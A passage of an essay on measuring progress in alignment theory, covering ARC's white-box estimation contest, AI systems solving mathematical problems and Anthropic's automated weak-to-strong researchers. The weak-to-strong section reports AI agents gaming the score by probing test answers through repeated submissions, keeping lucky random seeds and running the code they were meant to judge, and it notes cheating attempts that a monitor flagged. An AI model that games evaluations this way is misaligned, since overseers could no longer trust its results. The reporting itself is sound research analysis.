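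A mechanistic estimator does not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Winer applies this rule strictly, even to the parts of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. It also may not derive a complicated object from the weights and then sample that object instead. ARC wants this strictness because a deceptive system could behave well on every sampled input.

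The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture, as stated by Hilton and colleagues, that any computational process that starts from a random input has a mechanistic estimator of its average output that performs at least as well as random sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) explain the intuition that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. For trained networks, they add the condition that the estimator also receives a record of the training.

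They acknowledge that the conjecture is bold. It would imply, for instance, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and each network's strategies, without having them play. The evidence so far comes mainly from examples, such as the mechanistic estimators Hilton and colleagues found that beat sampling on several problems, including estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula. The counterexample that refuted their stronger conjecture does not refute this one.

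### Cumulant propagation

The contest has the same set-up as the paper by Wu and colleagues. Their method is easiest to understand from the first layer. A weighted sum of independent normal numbers is also normal, and its standard deviation s can be calculated from the weights. Replacing negative values with zero gives an average of s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. This calculation gives the exact average with a few hundred multiplications per neuron, while sampling can only approximate it.

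Later layers are harder because their inputs are no longer normal or independent. Wu and colleagues approximate the distribution at each layer using numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided the distribution is. These and all higher-order cumulants are zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates how each layer changes the cumulants, until it has the averages for the last layer. Tracking more orders can make the estimate more accurate, but the computation grows quickly. A layer with 256 neurons has 256³, or almost 17 million, third-order cumulants (though many are duplicates).

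Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, their best algorithm reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, the number of neurons in each layer. The proof assumes that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not, but experiments with ReLU networks gave similar results. With the same amount of computation at width 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less on networks with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

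They also tested rare events by making the last layer output 1 when a sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The third-order method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events 100 times rarer than 1 in 5,695, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability, while sampling did worse than guessing zero. Estimating rare events is closer to ARC's goal than anything the contest measures, because entrants only have to estimate ordinary averages.

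Even a perfect solution to the contest would leave most of ARC's problem unsolved. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, and their methods have good guarantees only for random networks. ARC is betting that researchers can first learn to analyse random networks and then adapt the analysis at each step of training. It kept trained networks out of the contest partly because entrants could have spent a lot of computation beforehand fitting a predictor to examples.

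### What the score measures

AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* defines the score for each network as

score = error × max(0.5, computation used ÷ budget).

The error is the average squared difference from the reference answers, and lower scores are better. If an entry exceeds the budget, the program replaces its answers with zeros. The floor of 0.5 prevents inaccurate methods that use very little computation from winning.

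Suppose one run of the network costs c and its output has variance v. Sampling with N runs has an error of v/N and uses Nc of the budget B. As long as Nc/B is above the floor,

score = (v/N) × (Nc/B) = vc/B.

N has disappeared, so the number of samples makes no difference. The table shows this with the error at full budget set to 1.

| Share of budget | Error | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
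| 50% | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.5 (floor) | 2 |

Halving the number of samples doubles the error and halves the cost, which leaves the score unchanged. Below the floor, saving computation earns nothing.

The formula is well chosen because it makes the same comparison as the matching sampling principle. Above the floor, an entry's score divided by the score of plain sampling equals the entry's error divided by the error that sampling would have had with the same computation. An entry with one third of sampling's score therefore has one third of the error that sampling would have had with the same computation, regardless of how much computation the entry used.

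But the principle also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, and nobody has defined "mechanistic" precisely enough for a program to check. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, because it ultimately wants whatever works best. It "strongly" expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. If ARC was right, a low score would eventually be evidence of a good mechanistic method, even without a precise definition of the term.

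### Sampling leads in Phase 1

The warm-up round used eight-layer networks, and the leading entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method combined with small learned networks. AIcrowd opened Phase 1 on 18 June 2026 with $50,000 in prizes and 32-layer networks. ARC knew that its algorithms scaled poorly with depth, and expected the added depth to favour entrants who took mechanistic analysis further. When AIcrowd opened the next phase, it reported that the best-performing methods had instead "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

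One popular variant used the fact that doubling an input to these networks doubles every output, so entrants could average over the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, made from 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, each used in both directions. Every axis makes the same angle with every axis in the other sets, which covers the possible directions very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than plain sampling with this design.

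The directions are no longer random, but the method is still not mechanistic, because it runs chosen inputs through the network and assumes the other inputs behave similarly. It resembles the quasi-Monte Carlo methods described earlier, which are the reason ARC did not use finite cumulative squared error as a stand-in for "mechanistic".

Much of the public information about other entries comes from James Henry, a contestant who catalogued their methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* and extended the catalogue after more entrants had published (Henry, 2026). Team Puffi's entry, described in *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, had one of the best published scores. It combined the evenly spread directions with a mechanistic analysis of the early layers. The team compared this analysis with its samples at the ninth layer and used the discrepancy to correct the final answer. The contribution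 from mechanistic analysis was real but fairly small. According to Henry, the correction reduced the final error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

Team Puffi also submitted a purely mechanistic estimator. In the team's tests on 32-layer networks, it had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method and 48% less than the fourth-order method, while using roughly 1/200 of the fourth-order method's computation. This estimator may be closer to what ARC was looking for than anything else Henry describes, but it scored 18 times worse than the team's main entry.

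| Method | Score (× 10⁻⁷, lower is better) | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Team Puffi's main entry | 0.91 | 7.1 times better |
| skye_nygaard's evenly spread directions | 1.55 | 4.2 times better |
| Plain sampling | 6.47 | – |
| Best methods using only averages and covariances | 8.6 to 9.3 | 1.3 to 1.4 times worse |
| Team Puffi's mechanistic entry | 16.5 | 2.6 times worse |

Anyone who looked only at the leaderboard would have ranked a substantial advance in mechanistic estimation below simply running the network on random inputs.

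Some of the gains also had little to do with understanding networks. In one entrant's breakdown of the improvement from better sampling, spreading the samples more evenly improved the score by a factor of 1.73, and calculating the first layer exactly improved it by a factor of 1.055. The largest gain in the breakdown, a factor of 2, came from using 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers, because the program counts 64-bit arithmetic as twice as much computation.

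### "Score prizes reward silence"

A leaderboard records how well an entry did but not how it worked. One entrant reviewed 1,405 graded submissions and found that 864 (61%) had better scores than their own, and nearly all of those were undocumented. Henry concluded that "score prizes reward silence", whereas prizes for contributions reward publishing. Even people who published withheld details. One write-up left out its author's public rank, and Henry's left out a sampling method while the competition was running.

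The figure of 864 probably overstates the number of hidden ideas. Each team could submit 50 entries a day in Phase 1, so many of these submissions may be slightly different versions of the same code. Some of the hidden methods may also become public later. According to AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording*, winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize to the next eligible team. But this rule doesn't cover the many teams that do not win, and possible winners still have a reason to keep their methods secret until the contest ends.

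The census has limits as evidence. Henry competed for the algorithmic prize himself, with an improved version of cumulant propagation described in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026). He used a language model to help digest the write-ups, and he mostly reports entrants' measurements of their own methods, which don't always agree. Team Puffi found that adding the last of the 129 sets of axes reduced error by about 19%, while another entrant put the reduction at about 0.9%. Most importantly, the census covers only published methods. It supports the claim that sampling dominated the published entries, but the claim that sampling led overall relies on a statement from AIcrowd.

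Still, the census and the write-ups contain much that the scores don't show. One entrant in the middle of the leaderboard replaced parts of a working estimator with their true values to find out how much a perfect version of each part would help. With the true averages and covariances at every layer, the score would have been about 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than Team Puffi's main entry but several times worse than the second-best score on the leaderboard at the time. Improving those two quantities alone would therefore not be enough to win. The entrant tested 54 families of methods in this way. Another entrant proved that, for an idealised infinitely wide network, no fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights could improve on the popular design by more than about 0.02%. Both negative results are useful, though neither improved its author's score.

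### Protecting the counter and the answers

A scored contest has to prevent entrants from getting good scores in ways unrelated to the task, an adversarial form of Goodhart's law. ARC warned at the start that its program for counting arithmetic was "definitely hackable". An entrant could cheat by tampering with the count or doing arithmetic that the program doesn't count. Language models make the problem worse, because an entrant may submit code written by one without knowing that it contains a cheat. ARC made entrants responsible for any cheating in their code, however they wrote it.

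In Phase 1, entrants could do some arithmetic outside the counter, and AIcrowd counted the time this took against them at an unfavourable rate. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned uncounted computation. Although a computer scores the contest, it still depends on some human judgment. Automated checks examine every submission, AI agents help examine anything suspicious, and a person decides the remaining cases. The sponsor can also refuse to accept a file included with a submission as data.

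Entrants could also tune their code to the particular networks used for the public leaderboard. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers replied that they ran every entry on 50 public and 50 private networks to compare the results. For the final ranking, AIcrowd planned to run each team's chosen entry on new, unseen networks, which should remove most of the benefit of tuning and also correct for luck. Another entrant calculated that the 50 public networks were probably easier than a random selection, so scores on new networks may be worse even for entries that weren't tuned to the public ones.

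Two entries at the top of the Phase 1 leaderboard scored 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, roughly 950 and 60 times better than Team Puffi's score. Both disappeared after a final rescoring. Henry wrote that the organisers had removed them without explanation, so it is unclear whether the entrants cheated or exploited a mistake in the scoring, or whether the entries failed for some other reason. Anyone measuring progress by the best score alone would have recorded a large advance and later had to retract it.

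Such scores are suspicious partly because the reference answers are averages estimated by sampling. Entrants estimated that these answers have an average squared error between 0.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. An estimator that calculated every true average perfectly would still appear to have an error of that size. An estimator could score better only by reproducing the random errors in the reference answers.

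### A wider and shallower network

Phase 2 banned uncounted computation, doubled the prize money to $100,000, and made the networks wider and shallower. AIcrowd said it changed their shape "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive".

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Budget (operations) | Network runs within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | about 65,000 |
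| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² | about 65,000 |

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of a method tracking cumulants up to order K, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (layers ÷ width)^K. Between the two phases, layers ÷ width fell by a factor of 8, so the conjectured limit on a third-order method's error fell by a factor of 8³ = 512. Sampling did not improve by the same measure, because the budget still allowed about 65,000 runs.

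Early results were consistent with this. In September, 504aldo's *Everything we tried* described a third-order estimator that was then in about tenth place. Its score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ was about 200 times better than that of sampling, including the sampling variants that had done well in Phase 1. Team Puffi's mechanistic entry had been 2.6 times worse than plain sampling in Phase 1. Relative to sampling, the two mechanistic entries therefore differ by a factor of more than 500, about as much as the change of shape alone might explain. The close match is partly a coincidence, since the estimators are quite different, but it would clearly be a mistake to read the two scores as a 500-fold advance in two months.

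504aldo's record does show progress within Phase 2, where the shape stayed the same. One of ARC's example programs, which tracks only averages and covariances, scored 3.93 × 10⁻⁷ on the same leaderboard, about 73 times worse than 504aldo's latest version. ARC's full third-order algorithm would have exceeded the budget by a factor of 3.7, so 504aldo first had to reduce its computation without losing accuracy. The next large improvement came from reconstructing much of the fourth-order information from the covariances with a single number per layer. This halved the score without adding computation, though 504aldo does not know why it works.

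After that, the error hardly changed. The score nearly halved again because 504aldo reduced the computation from 51% of the budget to 25%, partly with a faster way of multiplying matrices. Such savings matter if mechanistic methods are to become practical, but researchers learn little about neural networks from them, and they count as much toward the score as the discovery about fourth-order cumulants.

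504aldo published the method once it was clear that the entry would not catch the leaders, which fits Henry's remark about silence. Within days, one reader counted 13 identical submissions under other people's accounts, and another wrote that the post had helped them out of a dead end. Publication spread a good method, but the copies made the number of high scores an even worse guide to the number of ideas. The leader at the time scored about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ with a method that 504aldo could not work out, and nobody outside that team could be certain that it was mechanistic.

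The scoring floor also affects the comparison. AIcrowd's page gives it as 0.5, but 504aldo's scores use 0.1. Henry reports an average factor of 0.483 for Team Puffi's main entry, which would be impossible with a floor of 0.5, so the scoring seems to have used the lower value. ARC's example program uses 2.4% of the Phase 2 budget, so its score depends directly on the floor. It beats plain sampling by a factor of three with a floor of 0.1, but would lose by a factor of 1.6 with a floor of 0.5.

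Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and the winners were due to be announced on 15 November. As of 5 December 2026, the organisers do not appear to have published final results for either phase. Their original timetable includes a workshop at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, provisionally on 11 and 12 December. AIcrowd also promised a report on the final leaderboard that classifies the submitted methods, which should show how accurate the early impressions were.

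### A judged prize for ideas

ARC awards $30,000 of the main prizes at its own discretion, with $10,000 for Phase 1 and $20,000 for Phase 2. The remaining $120,000 goes to the best scores, so a team interested only in money still has more reason to lower its score than to explain a new idea.

ARC says in its guidelines that it will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas improved performance most over known methods. It is also interested in sampling methods that rely on a clever observation about structure. Entrants must disclose their use of language models and label explanations they have not checked as guesswork. If ARC notices dubious claims stated as fact, it may skip the submission.

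This combination deals with a weakness of each kind of contest. The program measures whether an idea works, so the judges do not have to guess, and the judges can recognise a mechanistic idea, which the program cannot do. But if ARC does start with the highest scores, it could overlook an entry like Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator, which improved greatly on earlier mechanistic methods but still lost to plain sampling. ARC could avoid this by comparing every mechanistic entry, whatever its rank, with the best previous mechanistic method.

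### Repairing the yardstick or bending it

The organisers saw that sampling was winning and changed the task in favour of the methods they preferred. On one view, this corrected a faulty measure. ARC ran the contest to improve mechanistic estimation, but the Phase 1 score mostly rewarded better sampling. A score that ranks Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator below random sampling is of little use for tracking improvements in such estimators. In Phase 2, the leading positions that 504aldo could explain depended on cumulants, and better analysis led to better scores.

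The organisers announced the new shape and their reason for it when they opened Phase 2, applied it to everyone, and still allowed sampling. The change didn't give the prize to an existing method, since ARC's own third-order algorithm did not fit within the budget. The new shape may also be more realistic. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128, which is much closer to the 1 to 64 of Phase 2 than to the 1 to 8 of Phase 1. However, a layer of a language model does far more than a layer in the contest.

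The case against the change is that a favourable result counts for less when the sponsor has changed the test after an unfavourable one. Before the contest, ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms for networks with 256 neurons per layer and 8 layers to be mechanistic. Phase 1 tested the same idea on deeper networks, and the result was unfavourable. The favourable result in Phase 2 counts for even less because Wu and colleagues had already proved, at least for polynomial activation functions, that mechanistic methods win when a network of fixed depth is wide enough. It is therefore not very surprising that mechanistic methods won in Phase 2, and only the size of their lead is informative.

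The change also moved the contest away from the hardest part of the problem. The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for networks of every shape, and Wu and colleagues left open whether it holds at great depth, one of the main questions about it. New ideas would be most valuable for network shapes where sampling outperforms other methods. The organisers expect 16 layers to remain a challenge, but the ratio of layers to width suggests a much easier one than in Phase 1.

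ARC's prediction was about the best possible algorithms, not the best that anyone could find in a few weeks, so Phase 1 is only weak evidence against the matching sampling principle. But ARC could make the same argument after any number of defeats, so the contest can support its view much more easily than it can count against it.

The change made the score better at comparing mechanistic methods with one another but worse at testing whether they can beat sampling, so whether it was a repair depends on what the contest is supposed to measure. It also broke the continuity of the record, because Phase 1 and Phase 2 scores can't be compared directly. The change was probably right for improving ARC's algorithms. For judging ARC's research direction, though, the Phase 1 result deserves at least as much weight as the Phase 2 result, because it was less predictable.

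The organisers could run the best entries on networks of many shapes instead of choosing one. For each width, they would report the number of layers at which the best sampling method starts to beat the best mechanistic one. If that number rose from year to year, mechanistic methods would be gaining on sampling, and a sponsor could not produce the increase by picking a favourable shape. Someone would still have to decide which entries count as mechanistic.

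## What happens to the measure when AI solves the problems

A list of open problems measures a field's progress only while solving one takes substantial effort from its researchers. AI systems removed much of that effort in mathematics during 2026, and they have begun to do the same in alignment theory.

Mathematicians have long used lists of problems to measure progress. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven Millennium Problems, partly to record the hardest questions of the time, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses the rate at which people solve problems on older lists, including the Clay Institute's, as a "crude metric" of the pace of mathematics. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Thomas Bloom hoped that modern techniques would clear away the obscure problems on his website of Erdős problems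 and leave a core that could "demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", though in some cases someone had only found or checked an old solution.

### A third of the famous problems in six months

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another Millennium Problem, as Chivers reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, always have a smooth solution. The model needed 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more long-standing problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis,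 a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The most solved in any single year of that period was four, so the new annual rate was 16 times the old record. At that pace, the other 68 would last about 13 months, after which the list could no longer measure progress. djbinder also found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

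Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage that nobody has to judge their importance after seeing which ones were solved. But it measures fame as much as importance. Many papers mention the Riemann hypothesis because their theorems assume it, while a neglected question that could open a new subject would rank low. The count also gives the hundredth problem the same weight as the first. In a field as small as alignment theory, a few prolific writers could determine the ranking.

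### Solutions without a scale

If AI can solve problems easily, a solution is weaker evidence that the field has advanced. In the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule, researchers would solve a hard problem with probability 0.3 after an advance and 0.02 without one, so a solution raised an observer's confidence in an advance from 50% to 94%. Now suppose an AI system would independently solve the same problem with probability 0.32, whether or not the field had advanced. The chance of a solution becomes 1 − 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.52 after an advance and 1 − 0.98 × 0.68 = 0.33 without one. A solution then raises confidence from 50% to only 61%.

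A problem's age has also become a poor guide to its difficulty. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two results from late July 2026 in its account of AI's best month in mathematics. One refuted a 30-year-old conjecture, and the other, a week later, refuted a 153-year-old one.

Developers also choose which successes to announce. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, each solving a long-standing problem or making substantial progress on one. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at public prices, or $200 each, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. But OpenAI called the ten "a selection". According to a comment at the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown of OpenAI mentioned that its researchers had also tried other problems without success, including Millennium Problems.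 The commenter guessed that at most 1% to 5% of the attempts had worked. If the true figure was 2%, and a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each solution cost about $10,000 including the failures.

With the October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, which provides a denominator for the success rate. It did not disclose which problems the model failed to solve. The table shows how much the apparent success rate depends on the set of problems.

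| Set of problems | Size | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything OpenAI tried before announcing its ten results | Not disclosed | At least 10 | At most 1–5%, by an outsider's guess |
| Epoch AI's open problems, around the time of those results | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372, some only partly | 9% |
| The top 500 problems in one ranking, counting only the October release | 500 | 90 | 18% |
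| djbinder's most-mentioned problems, over six months | 100 | 32 | 32% |

The figure of 90 comes from thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. The rows cover different dates and models, so the table doesn't show a trend.

Competition also influences which problems developers try. OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Millennium Problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to announce a solution to a problem in agent foundations, so a lack of announcements there is weak evidence of what AI could solve.

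Publishing failed attempts would restore some of the lost information about how hard problems are. A problem that a strong model has failed to solve in a serious, recorded attempt is probably harder than one that has merely been open for decades. The benchmark of unsolved Erdős problems described earlier, on which GPT-6 Astra had little success, comes close to the core of hard problems that Bloom had hoped to isolate. But such evidence goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's earlier attempts at the Millennium Problems failed, and one of those problems was solved in September.

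Software security has a similar counting problem. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found that databases of known vulnerabilities were growing much faster than databases of exploited ones, and that discovery of severe flaws had generally accelerated less than discovery of minor ones. Counting every discovery equally would have overstated the acceleration in finding the vulnerabilities that matter most.

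### Answers without explanations

Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean, without a version that people could read. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that mathematics is really about the question "why?", which the proof does not answer at all. Others soon compressed the code to 76,000 lines, and some Fields medallists are starting to understand the argument, so people may still get an explanation.

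After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reports that the prominent mathematician Terence Tao later shared a statement asking mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI and return to science that "centers human understanding".

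The effort of solving problems matters partly because it produces the next questions. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that good conjectures are limited and that mathematicians have replenished them by struggling with the old ones. If AI solves the problems on a list without that struggle, nobody may be ready to write the next list.

Solved problems can also draw credit away from the concepts behind them. The mathematician David Bessis permanently raised his standing by solving a classical conjecture about reflection groups. He had also written two definitions, one of which made the proof possible. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he describes himself as two mathematicians and calls the one who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" of the better one, who wrote the definitions. Alignment theory depends even more on definitions. Logical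 induction, for instance, was largely a new criterion.

The value of an unreadable proof to alignment depends on what people want from it. If a theorem guaranteed that a particular system would never resist shutdown, a computer-checked proof would be enough, provided the statement was right and described the real system. If the theorem is meant to replace confused concepts with better ones, as Demski and Garrabrant hoped of their work, a proof that nobody has read achieves very little.

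### The bounty on natural latents

Both uses of a proof came up in the one bounty in alignment theory that AI has largely settled. John Wentworth, later joined by many readers, had worked on it with David Lorell since they offered $500 for a proof in April 2025. Their conjecture concerns two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, and a hidden variable Λ. Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if each of these quantities is at most ε:

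- I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information that X₁ gives about X₂ once Λ is known
- I(Λ; X₂ | X₁), the information that X₂ adds about Λ once X₁ is known
- I(Λ; X₁ | X₂), the same with X₁ and X₂ exchanged

For a deterministic latent, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) replace the last two. They measure how much uncertainty about Λ remains when only X₁ or only X₂ is known.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two sets of 500 rolls of the same biased die. The exact bias is a stochastic latent. Either set is enough to estimate the bias roughly, but not to ten decimal places. To get a deterministic latent, one has to drop the decimals that can't be inferred, but keep enough that one set of rolls doesn't help predict the other once the rounded bias is known. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a proof that this is always possible with an error of roughly ε. They said that 2ε or 3ε would be fine and that anything much larger might be a judgement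 call.

One reader gave the problem to Google's Gemini in 2025 and got no proof. Wentworth and Lorell posted a proof with a factor of 9 that August, but it contained the invalid step described earlier. In January 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* gave partial results, including a general limit on the error from very simple latents, such as a copy of X₁.

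Lorell then spent about a month having frontier language models write a proof in Lean, and posted it in August 2026. The proof shows that some deterministic latent always has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. A reader who had independently written out the conjecture in Lean, without AI, connected the new proof to that version and checked it again. This mattered because a model can prove a slightly different statement from the one people wanted.

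Readers used AI to lower C to 698, and it later fell to 96. Another proof showed that C cannot be below 1.948, and Lorell expects the true value to be about 2. The conjecture in effect became a small scored contest, and someone opened a prediction market on the constant.

Whether this meets the original bounty is debatable. If each stochastic error is at most ε, their total is at most 3ε, so C = 96 guarantees only that each deterministic error is at most 288ε. The bounty was for a bound of 2ε or 3ε. The result settles the main question, whether any fixed constant works, but a strict reading of the 2025 wording would leave the problem open.

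The incorrect proof was also the more valuable of the two. Wentworth and Lorell said that their 2025 proof, which turned out to be wrong, had brought new insights, and they expected the theorem to support nearly all their later work on natural latents. Lorell thought the correct 2026 proof was too ugly to write out in prose. He hopes that a tighter constant will come with a more readable argument, since a proof with a constant far above the true one probably doesn't show why the theorem holds. One contributor who had used a great many tokens on the problem doubted that it was especially important to the wider research agenda.

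AI also settled a stronger version that a reader had preferred, in which the deterministic latent's first error could not be larger than the stochastic latent's. Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in which X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a noisy copy of it. A stochastic latent can reveal X₁ 1% of the time and otherwise reveal nothing. This slightly lowers the first error and adds only 1% as much error elsewhere as revealing X₁ every time. A deterministic latent cannot reveal X₁ only occasionally, so it has to add 100 times as much error elsewhere. Replacing 1% with a smaller number makes this ratio arbitrarily large, so no constant works. The reader agreed that the stronger version was false.

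Few other cases are known. The clearest is an OpenAI model's counterexample to ARC's conjecture about squared error. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is still open. Alignment theory has few closed-ended problems for AI to solve, so the small number of cases probably reflects the supply of problems as much as the ability of the models.

### Formalising a theorem for learning theory

AI can also help alignment theory without solving an open problem. Resolution, an AI safety start-up formerly called Sequent, used it to formalise the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. A singularity is a point where a shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. Hironaka showed how to replace a shape that has singularities with a smooth one that keeps its essential structure.

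Singular learning theory applies this to the solutions that a neural network might learn, where it matters how much room surrounds each one. Suppose a network has a single weight w. If its error is w², the settings with an error below 0.0001 span a width of 0.02. If its error is w⁴, they span 0.2. The flatter solution has ten times as much room, so an idealised learner is more likely to end up near it. In a network with many weights, the best settings can form shapes that cross one another, and the room around them is hard to measure. Hironaka's theorem supplies coordinates in which the error becomes a simple product of powers, like the w² and w⁴ above.

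Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478* how Resolution did the work. A researcher and a group of agents wrote two plans, one for people to read and a 112-page version divided into tiny steps. An orchestrating agent directed others to do the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the work stayed on track. They produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000 in tokens.

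A tally of open problems would not have changed, because Hironaka had proved the theorem 62 years earlier. The benefit is a library that agents can build on without a person checking every step. Resolution has already used it to extend parts of singular learning theory. The eventual goal, called "patterning", is to shape how models learn.

Before any of this makes an AI system safer, researchers would have to show that the theory's predictions hold for large networks trained in the usual way. The theory mostly describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights, whereas developers gradually adjust one complete setting. Researchers would also have to connect the geometry of a solution to behaviour people care about, such as deception, and find a practical way to steer training. Lean can check the mathematics in these steps but not whether it describes a real model.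 AISI's question about which training conditions lead to which outcomes is still open for the same reason.

### Nine automated researchers and one score

Anthropic tested AI on a scored alignment problem, though an experimental one. In weak-to-strong supervision, a weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

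(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy).

The best possible accuracy is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scored 60% and the best possible were 80%, a student at 70% would have recovered half the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used small models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and a shared forum, then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison isn't equal, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total and could invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones.

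The agents also tried to game the score. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, so an agent could find the right answer to a test question by changing its own answer and seeing whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. In a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, without using the teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. The researchers detected and disqualified entries that relied on cheating, but repeated scoring on the same test data could still have inflated the best result.

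New tasks gave a better indication of what the agents had found. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the best result from human methods. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When a method was tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only half a point and within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the method Wen and colleagues name had scored 0.78, well below the best, and they suspect they applied it badly. This one failed transfer is therefore weak evidence against the agents' methods in general, but it shows that a score of 0.97 on small models cannot be taken as progress on the models people use.

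In a later experiment, closer to production, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 correct alignment failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a set of safety tests, compared with 72% for the released model. A monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts from the wider study. The agents mostly refined published techniques. The tests covered only failures that somebody already knew how to test for, and Anthropic acknowledged that the range was narrow.

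### Who writes the next problem?

If AI can raise almost any well-defined score, the scarce skill may be choosing what to score. Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is therefore moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic chose weak-to-strong supervision because it has a single objective measure, which most alignment problems lack. Examples from theoretical work also fit this view. Bloom often had to work out what Erdős meant before anyone could solve a problem, and ARC's precise conjecture about squared error turned out to be the wrong target.

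But AI systems are beginning to write problems as well. When Claude Opus 5 refuted the stronger conjecture about natural latents, it also proposed a replacement that avoids the counterexample and includes the proved theorem as a special case. Proposing such a replacement is ordinary work for a mathematician, but it requires training.

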